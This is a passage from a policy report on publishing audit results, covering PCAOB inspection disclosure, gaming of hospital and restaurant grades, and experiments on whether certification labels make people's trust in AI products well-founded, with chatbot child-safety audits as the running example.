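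The firm then has 12 months to deal with those criticisms. It can get comments from the regulator's staff on a draft of its evidence before making a final submission. The staff recommend whether to accept the repairs, and the board decides. If the board is not satisfied, the PCAOB makes the criticisms public.

The advantage of this design is that the firm still has something to lose while it decides whether to make repairs. Suppose a repair costs $2 million and publication would lose the firm $5 million in business. If the regulator published the criticism on the first day, the $5 million would already be gone, and the firm would make the repair only if that would win back enough clients. Under the twelve-month rule, the firm can avoid the whole loss by making the repair. If it expects a 90% chance of publication without the repair, leaving the fault alone would cost it $4.5 million on average,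 more than twice the price of the repair. But if it expects a lenient regulator and puts the chance at only 30%, the average cost falls to $1.5 million, and the firm would expect to save money by doing nothing.

*No news is bad news*, a study of the large firms that the regulator inspects every year, gives some evidence that the threat works. It covers 2007 to 2015, when publication often came one to four years later than expected, so the researchers looked at what happened after the 12 months ran out, even if the regulator had not yet published anything. The firms' audit fees eventually fell, which suggests damage to their reputations, and the firms tried to improve the quality of their clients' financial reports. Other causes are possible because the period includes the financial crisis and the firms that faced criticism were not chosen at random.

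Small audit firms can respond to published criticism by deregistering, which means giving up the right to audit listed companies. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* (2017) examined 158 published sets of criticisms and found that the number of faults affected smaller firms' decisions to deregister. This may protect investors if the worst firms leave, but it does not correct the faults.

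The largest audit firms seem able to tolerate publication. In February 2025, the PCAOB published criticisms of Deloitte and Grant Thornton from its 2021 inspections. Thomson Reuters reports in *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues for Fourth Year* (2025) that this was the fourth time in a row that each firm had failed to satisfy the board, and that the process can take a long time while firms negotiate over repairs. Few other firms can audit a large company, so Deloitte may not lose many clients over a published criticism. The PCAOB still uses the rule, and on 1 September 2026 it published further parts of two older reports because of unrepaired faults (PCAOB, 2026).

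The secrecy also makes the reports less useful to clients choosing an auditor. In its *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms*, the PCAOB warned that publishing a criticism is not a broad judgement of how one firm compares with others. Lennox and Pittman found in 2010 that companies did not treat the inspection reports as a valuable guide to audit quality. But later research by Aobdia and Shroff, which Audit Analytics discusses in *The PCAOB's Effect on Auditor Market Share*, found that inspected firms gained 3.5–6.4% in market share compared with uninspected ones, though those with serious criticisms gained nothing.

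### How organisations game a published measure

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on deaths after heart surgery. A surgeon could improve a published death rate by operating more safely or by avoiding the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the report cards had done more harm than good. Ho and colleagues attribute that result to hospitals' selection of patients.

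Suppose a hospital operates on 100 patients, 80 with a 1% risk of death and 20 with a 10% risk. It can expect 2.8 deaths. If it turns away the 20 sickest patients, its expected death rate falls to 1% without any operation becoming safer, and the people who most need surgery may go without it. The report cards adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon who examines a patient can see risks that the adjustment misses.

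A chatbot company could do something similar by banning teenagers and then reporting no failures among teenage users, even though many teenagers had lied about their age to use the product. The test should therefore include teenagers whom the product has mistaken for adults. A company could also easily improve the figure by ending every conversation that mentions distress. Publishing the over-refusal rate guards against this.

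Inspectors can also make a measure less reliable by becoming more lenient. The share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83%, but the Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that inspectors relaxed their standards over time. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Daniel Ho studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten places and found serious flaws in grading, including inflated grades in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York. If a B can drive customers away, owners have more reason to dispute it, and inspectors may give an A to avoid the argument.

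The accounting regulator's inspection results are now open to similar doubt. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, in Accounting Today, reports that inspectors found significant faults in only six of the 64 PricewaterhouseCoopers audits they reviewed in 2025, or about 9%. But the regulator had a mostly new board, and *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that there is reason to suspect pressure on the inspection programme to overlook faults at the largest firms. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the audits or the inspections have changed. AI audits also need an independent check, as hospital admissions provided, however imperfectly, for restaurant grades. Testers could provide one by using ordinary accounts, without an invitation from the developer.

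### Whether the same conditions hold for AI

Publicity seems to work best when the measure is simple, people who see it can act on it, inspectors return, and a bad result harms the organization. Not every successful case had all four. Most employers could expect to go years without an OSHA inspection, for example, but a press release still put them at risk of unionization and lost customers.

A restaurant's hygiene grade is easy to understand because it summarises one visit to one kitchen. A chatbot has many safeguards, and a single grade for all of them could hide a dangerous weakness in one. Simple measures are still possible for particular harms. For example, a parent could understand "the chatbot missed signs of danger in 7 of 100 test conversations, and treated 3 of 100 ordinary questions as emergencies". But companies would quickly learn to improve any number they knew the public was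 watching, so the auditor would have to keep changing the test conversations.

Parents have a harder time acting on the information than diners, who can see a C and walk to the next restaurant. A parent who reads that one chatbot misses signs of danger usually has no comparable figure for its competitors, and the teenager may choose the chatbot. The Yelp experiment suggests showing results at the moment of choice, such as on the app store page or the screen where a parent links an account. Johnson's findings on unions suggest looking to groups with more bargaining power than individual parents. A school district that buys thousands of accounts could refuse to renew its contract until a retest succeeds, and app stores and insurers have similar power over companies.

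AI differs most from the other industries in its need for repeat inspection. Inspectors visited each Los Angeles restaurant about twice a year, and a kitchen that was clean in March would probably look much the same in April. A chatbot can change every week. If each weekly update had a 1% chance of seriously weakening the self-harm safeguard, the chance of at least one such update would be about 4% between monthly tests, 41% between yearly audits and 65% between audits two years apart. Monthly audits of the whole company would be impractical, but an auditor could run a smaller set of test conversations every month at times the company could not predict, just as Brazil's mayors could not predict when the lottery would select them for an audit.

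The consequences of a bad audit result vary widely between AI companies. European regulators can impose large fines, and California can seek penalties for each child affected, but in many places a company risks little beyond bad publicity. Companies with popular chatbots may be able to withstand that, as Deloitte seems to have done. Brazil's experience suggests that an audit report has more effect if it also goes to someone who can bring a case.

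The accounting rule could suit some faults in AI companies. Under that rule, investors don't learn about weak quality controls for a year, which is tolerable because the regulator publishes faults in individual audits straight away. A regulator of AI companies could likewise publish faults such as missing parental alerts immediately, but publish weaknesses in a company's internal procedures only if the company fails to fix them by a deadline. Those weaknesses might include poor training of the people who review alerts, or routinely changing the detector without a second approval. Twelve months would be too long for a product that may have had 50 updates by then. Three months would be closer to the deadlines that software companies already meet, and the criticism should stay private only if a retest, rather than the company's word, confirms the repair.

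## Experiments and surveys on whether audits raise trust

Hygiene grades affected where diners spent their money, but nobody has comparable sales figures for audited chatbots. The evidence on trust in audited AI comes from surveys and online experiments, mostly using invented products and a simple label instead of an audit summary. Accounting researchers have tested how investors respond to disclosures about audit quality, as in *The influence of audit quality disclosures on investor perception and investment likelihood*, but psychologists and computer scientists seem to have done most of the work on AI.

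### What an audit should do to trust

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a product when a researcher asks. It differs from willingness to use the product, since people sometimes use things they distrust. Well-founded trust rises when a product is safer and falls when it is more dangerous. Researchers call the process of making trust well-founded "trust calibration". In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) define it as aligning people's trust with what a model can do, and note that studies often rely on general trust ratings with no link to the product's performance.

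An audit should produce well-founded trust, even if average trust falls as a result. Suppose parents rate their trust in two chatbots from 0 to 100, and one chatbot is much better than the other at noticing a teenager in danger:

| What parents see | Trust in the safer chatbot | Trust in the weaker chatbot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| The same "independently audited" label on both | 70 | 70 | 70 |
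| Each chatbot's failure rate | 75 | 40 | 57.5 |

The label does not help parents tell the chatbots apart, and it makes them more confident in the weaker one. If a study measured only average trust, the label would look beneficial.

### The Swiss label study

*Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 Swiss adults. Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as planning a route. They rated their trust in the AI and willingness to use it. They then learned about the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certificate with 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users, and rated the same uses again, assuming the AI had earned the label.

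| Average rating out of 100 | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

Scharowski et al. describe these effects as small to medium, with standardised sizes between 0.27 and 0.51. These sizes compare the average change with how much the change varied from person to person. On the more familiar measure, which compares the average change with the spread of the original ratings, the largest effect is about 0.30 instead of 0.51.

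The study's main weakness is that it had no control group. Everyone gave a rating, heard about the label and then rated again. Between the two ratings, they also answered a question about whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision, so some participants probably guessed what the researchers expected. The foundation that owns the label paid 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey, although the researchers say they designed and analysed it independently.

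Every participant also saw a product that had passed, so the study cannot show whether people would have trusted a failing product less. In separate interviews with 12 people, some worried that a label without accuracy figures could encourage "blind trust". Scharowski et al. add that people cannot tell whether a product without the label failed its audit or never had one.

### Experiments with a comparison group

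Later experiments gave different participants different information, which makes the purpose harder to guess, and their results are mixed. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals on AI systems generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the institution that issued them.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group had an AI adviser with no assurance. A second had an AI adviser certified by TÜV, a German body best known for checking cars, and a third had an AI adviser that had been mathematically proved to work correctly. The fourth group had a certified human adviser.

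| | AI, no assurance | AI, certified | AI, proved | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Average investment | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 | €59,696 |
| Sense of understanding the adviser (1–5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |

Neither trust nor investment differed significantly between the three AI advisers. With groups of about 130 people, it is unlikely that the certificate raised trust by much more than 0.1 points. Its effect on investment is much less certain, because it could have raised the average by as much as €10,000, or lowered it by €5,000, without the study detecting it.

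The certificate may have failed to raise trust because its description told participants that TÜV had checked the adviser's standards and processes, but that this did not ensure the adviser worked correctly. Leaving their trust unchanged was a sensible response to that warning. If so, a plain statement of an audit's limits can prevent undeserved trust, but Tausch and colleagues did not test the certificate without the warning. The mathematical proof made participants feel that they understood the adviser better than those whose adviser had no assurance, although few of them could have followed such a proof.

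Tausch and colleagues also discuss an explanation from earlier research, that a label helps only while trust in the product is below a "tipping point". This fits the Swiss study, in which ratings rose most for the high-stakes uses that people had trusted least. It fits the investment study less well, because trust in the adviser without assurance was only slightly above the middle of the scale and had plenty of room to rise.

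A larger experiment did find that certification raised trust. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of the research, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, those with a certified system rated their trust in it at 3.53 on average, against 3.19 for those with an uncertified one. They were also slightly less vigilant, which would be bad if the system then made mistakes.

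### Good labels against bad ones

An audit can also find problems, so it matters whether people respond to a poor result. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026), 100 adults in Germany and Austria looked at invented smart fridges and voice assistants. Some products had a traffic-light label that used red, yellow and green to show how well the product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI, and others had no label.

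Participants trusted and accepted a product more, and were more inclined to use it, when its label was yellow rather than red, and more still when it was green. They would also pay more for a product with a better label. Advertising slogans did not affect their trust. Participants who knew more about AI trusted products with green labels more, and those with red labels less, than other participants did.

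Each participant saw every colour, and the products differed in little else, so the experiment probably exaggerates how much a label would influence someone who also considers price and convenience. It is still good evidence that people notice a bad result and do not treat every label as a recommendation.

The same experiment shows how easily a label could mislead participants. Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random and never told participants how well a product had to do to earn green, yet they still followed the colours. They had no other evidence of quality, so this was reasonable, but they would have trusted a careless auditor's green label just as much.

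Participants rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one. If labels were voluntary, a company that expected a red label would therefore do better to have none. Compulsory publication removes that option, provided the public can see which companies must be audited.

### Choices that earn or lose money

The strongest evidence on well-founded trust comes from an experiment in which people earned money for correct answers. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 people each made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin image showed signs of cancer. For each decision, they could answer themselves or choose one of ten simulated AI systems to answer for them. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%.

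Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score from earlier tests. The score was helpful but not fully reliable, because a third of the bad systems also had a high score, much as a real model may do well on a benchmark and badly in use. The table shows how often a participant could expect a correct answer from an AI system. People working alone get about 55% of such decisions right.

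| Good systems out of ten | Choosing by name only | Choosing one with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 68% | 81% |
| 4 | 45% | 65% |
| 1 | 23% | 34% |

With four good systems, participants should use an AI system if they see the scores and work alone if they see only names. With one good system, they should work alone either way.

Participants who saw only the systems' names used AI too little when most systems were good and too much when most were bad. Accuracy scores helped participants avoid bad systems, and the improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. But the scores did not change how often people used AI overall, so a survey of only their willingness to use AI might have missed this benefit.

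Another 30 participants had only one good system in the pool, but they also saw a data-quality rating that let them identify it with certainty. They would have been right 90% of the time if they had used it for every decision, but they used it for only about 58% of decisions and earned roughly 20% less than they could have. Complete information does not ensure that people will rely on a product as much as its quality justifies.

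The experiment used only accurate scores and named no auditor, so it tests the value of a published result, not trust in whoever published it. Participants also learned after each decision whether the answer was right, which is far more feedback than a parent gets when choosing a chatbot.

### Failures and repair dates

A system's performance can quickly come to affect trust more than its certificate does. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the bacteria experiment, certification had no direct effect on trust once people had used the system, and reliability became the main influence. But people were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly than when an uncertified one did, and this disappointment lowered their trust. In the investment study, learning whether the adviser had made or lost money likewise affected trust far more than its certificate did.

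In the bacteria experiment, people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. This apparent benefit may not reflect better judgement, because someone who followed all of the system's advice more often, including the wrong advice, would also improve on this measure.

These results imply that an exaggerated certificate is risky for an AI company, because customers may punish a failure more severely after being assured of safety. But customers have to notice the failure first. A parent who trusts an "audited" alert system and never receives an alert may conclude that all is well.

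Nobody appears to have tested whether publishing a repair date changes trust in an AI product. The study of the Swiss label comes closest, because a company must fix the faults an auditor finds before it can receive the label. But every participant saw the same label, so the study cannot separate the effect of the repairs from that of the label. People's reactions to failures show that bad news lowers trust, but not whether a promised or completed repair restores it.

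A simple experiment could directly test how information about repairs affects parents' trust. Researchers could show four groups of parents the same finding, for example that a chatbot missed danger in 15% of test conversations, with either no repair date, a future date, an overdue date, or a successful retest. Parents would then choose between that chatbot and a competitor for their own teenager. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who chose it would take nearly 400 parents in each group. If a future date raised trust as much as a successful retest, companies could gain by promising repairs, and summaries would need to distinguish more clearly between promised repairs and successfully retested ones.

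### Why survey answers are weak evidence

When researchers ask people directly, most say they want independent checks. In the Swiss study, 81% preferred an AI with a label and 71% said they would be more likely to accept its decisions. Almost half wanted the government to award labels, 37% preferred a non-governmental organisation, and only 5% chose a company. One person interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

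People who give these answers do not have to pay more for the audited product, wait longer for it or give up a product their friends use. The question also draws their attention to the audit, which they might ignore in an app store. They probably imagine a competent and thorough audit.

Financial advice offers a comparison. Tausch and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which about 71% of investors who had used robo-advisers said certification was very important in choosing a financial adviser. In Tausch and colleagues' own experiment, a certificate had no detectable effect on trust or on the amount people said they would invest. The experiment comes closer to measuring behaviour than a survey does, but the investments were hypothetical.

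Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, reports a similarly disappointing result for labels on AI-generated images. People in focus groups expected the labels to be helpful, but when the researchers used an online survey to measure how labels affected people's judgement of true and false posts, they found limited practical benefit.

People also use products they say they distrust. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* reports that 66% used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it with some regularity without being willing to trust it.

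Interviews with students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) suggest why. The students trusted human experts more than AI but relied heavily on AI because it was always available, anonymous and free of judgement. One said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". A teenager in distress may use a chatbot for the same reasons. A bad audit result might lower that teenager's trust without stopping them from using the chatbot, so publishing the finding cannot replace fixing the safeguard.

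Some organisations that promote independent checks also stand to profit from them. KPMG sells audits, and the Center for Audit Quality, whose *Building Trust in AI* (2025) calls assurance "essential", represents the audit profession. They may still be right, but evidence from real choices would be more persuasive than another survey of what people say they want.

### Undeserved trust and expert readers

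The most serious objection to public labels is that they may raise trust even when the audit is poor. Pfeuffer's random colours show this can happen. Tausch et al. describe a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal for online shops that covered their business and security practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products, which the seal did not cover. Scharowski et al. note that some products carry the European CE mark without meeting the standards behind it.

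Defenders of publication reply that most people do not need to read audits themselves, because experts and journalists can read them, expose weak ones and explain worrying results. Holznagel and Albert, for example, read the published European platform audits and found untested systems and undemanding benchmarks. They could not have found these problems from a label or from the kind of high-level summary that California requires.

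Whether an audit raises trust depends on how much the company and the auditor disclose. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) warn in *Don't Trust the Process* that AI developers may be tempted to misrepresent their systems' performance, and that limits on outside access make this easier. An expert who sees only the auditor's favourable opinion has little evidence to check.

Expert criticism also has to reach decision-makers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for independent certification, concedes that price, convenience, speed and brand still drive many decisions. It warns that a signal of quality remains "commercially weak" unless buyers, investors and regulators build it into their choices.

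A newspaper or consumer group could turn detailed audits into a simple comparison of chatbots, and the experiments with accuracy scores and traffic lights suggest that people would use it. Other experts could challenge that comparison only if the underlying results were public. Nobody seems to have tested the whole process, from a published audit to an expert's criticism to a parent's choice of chatbot.
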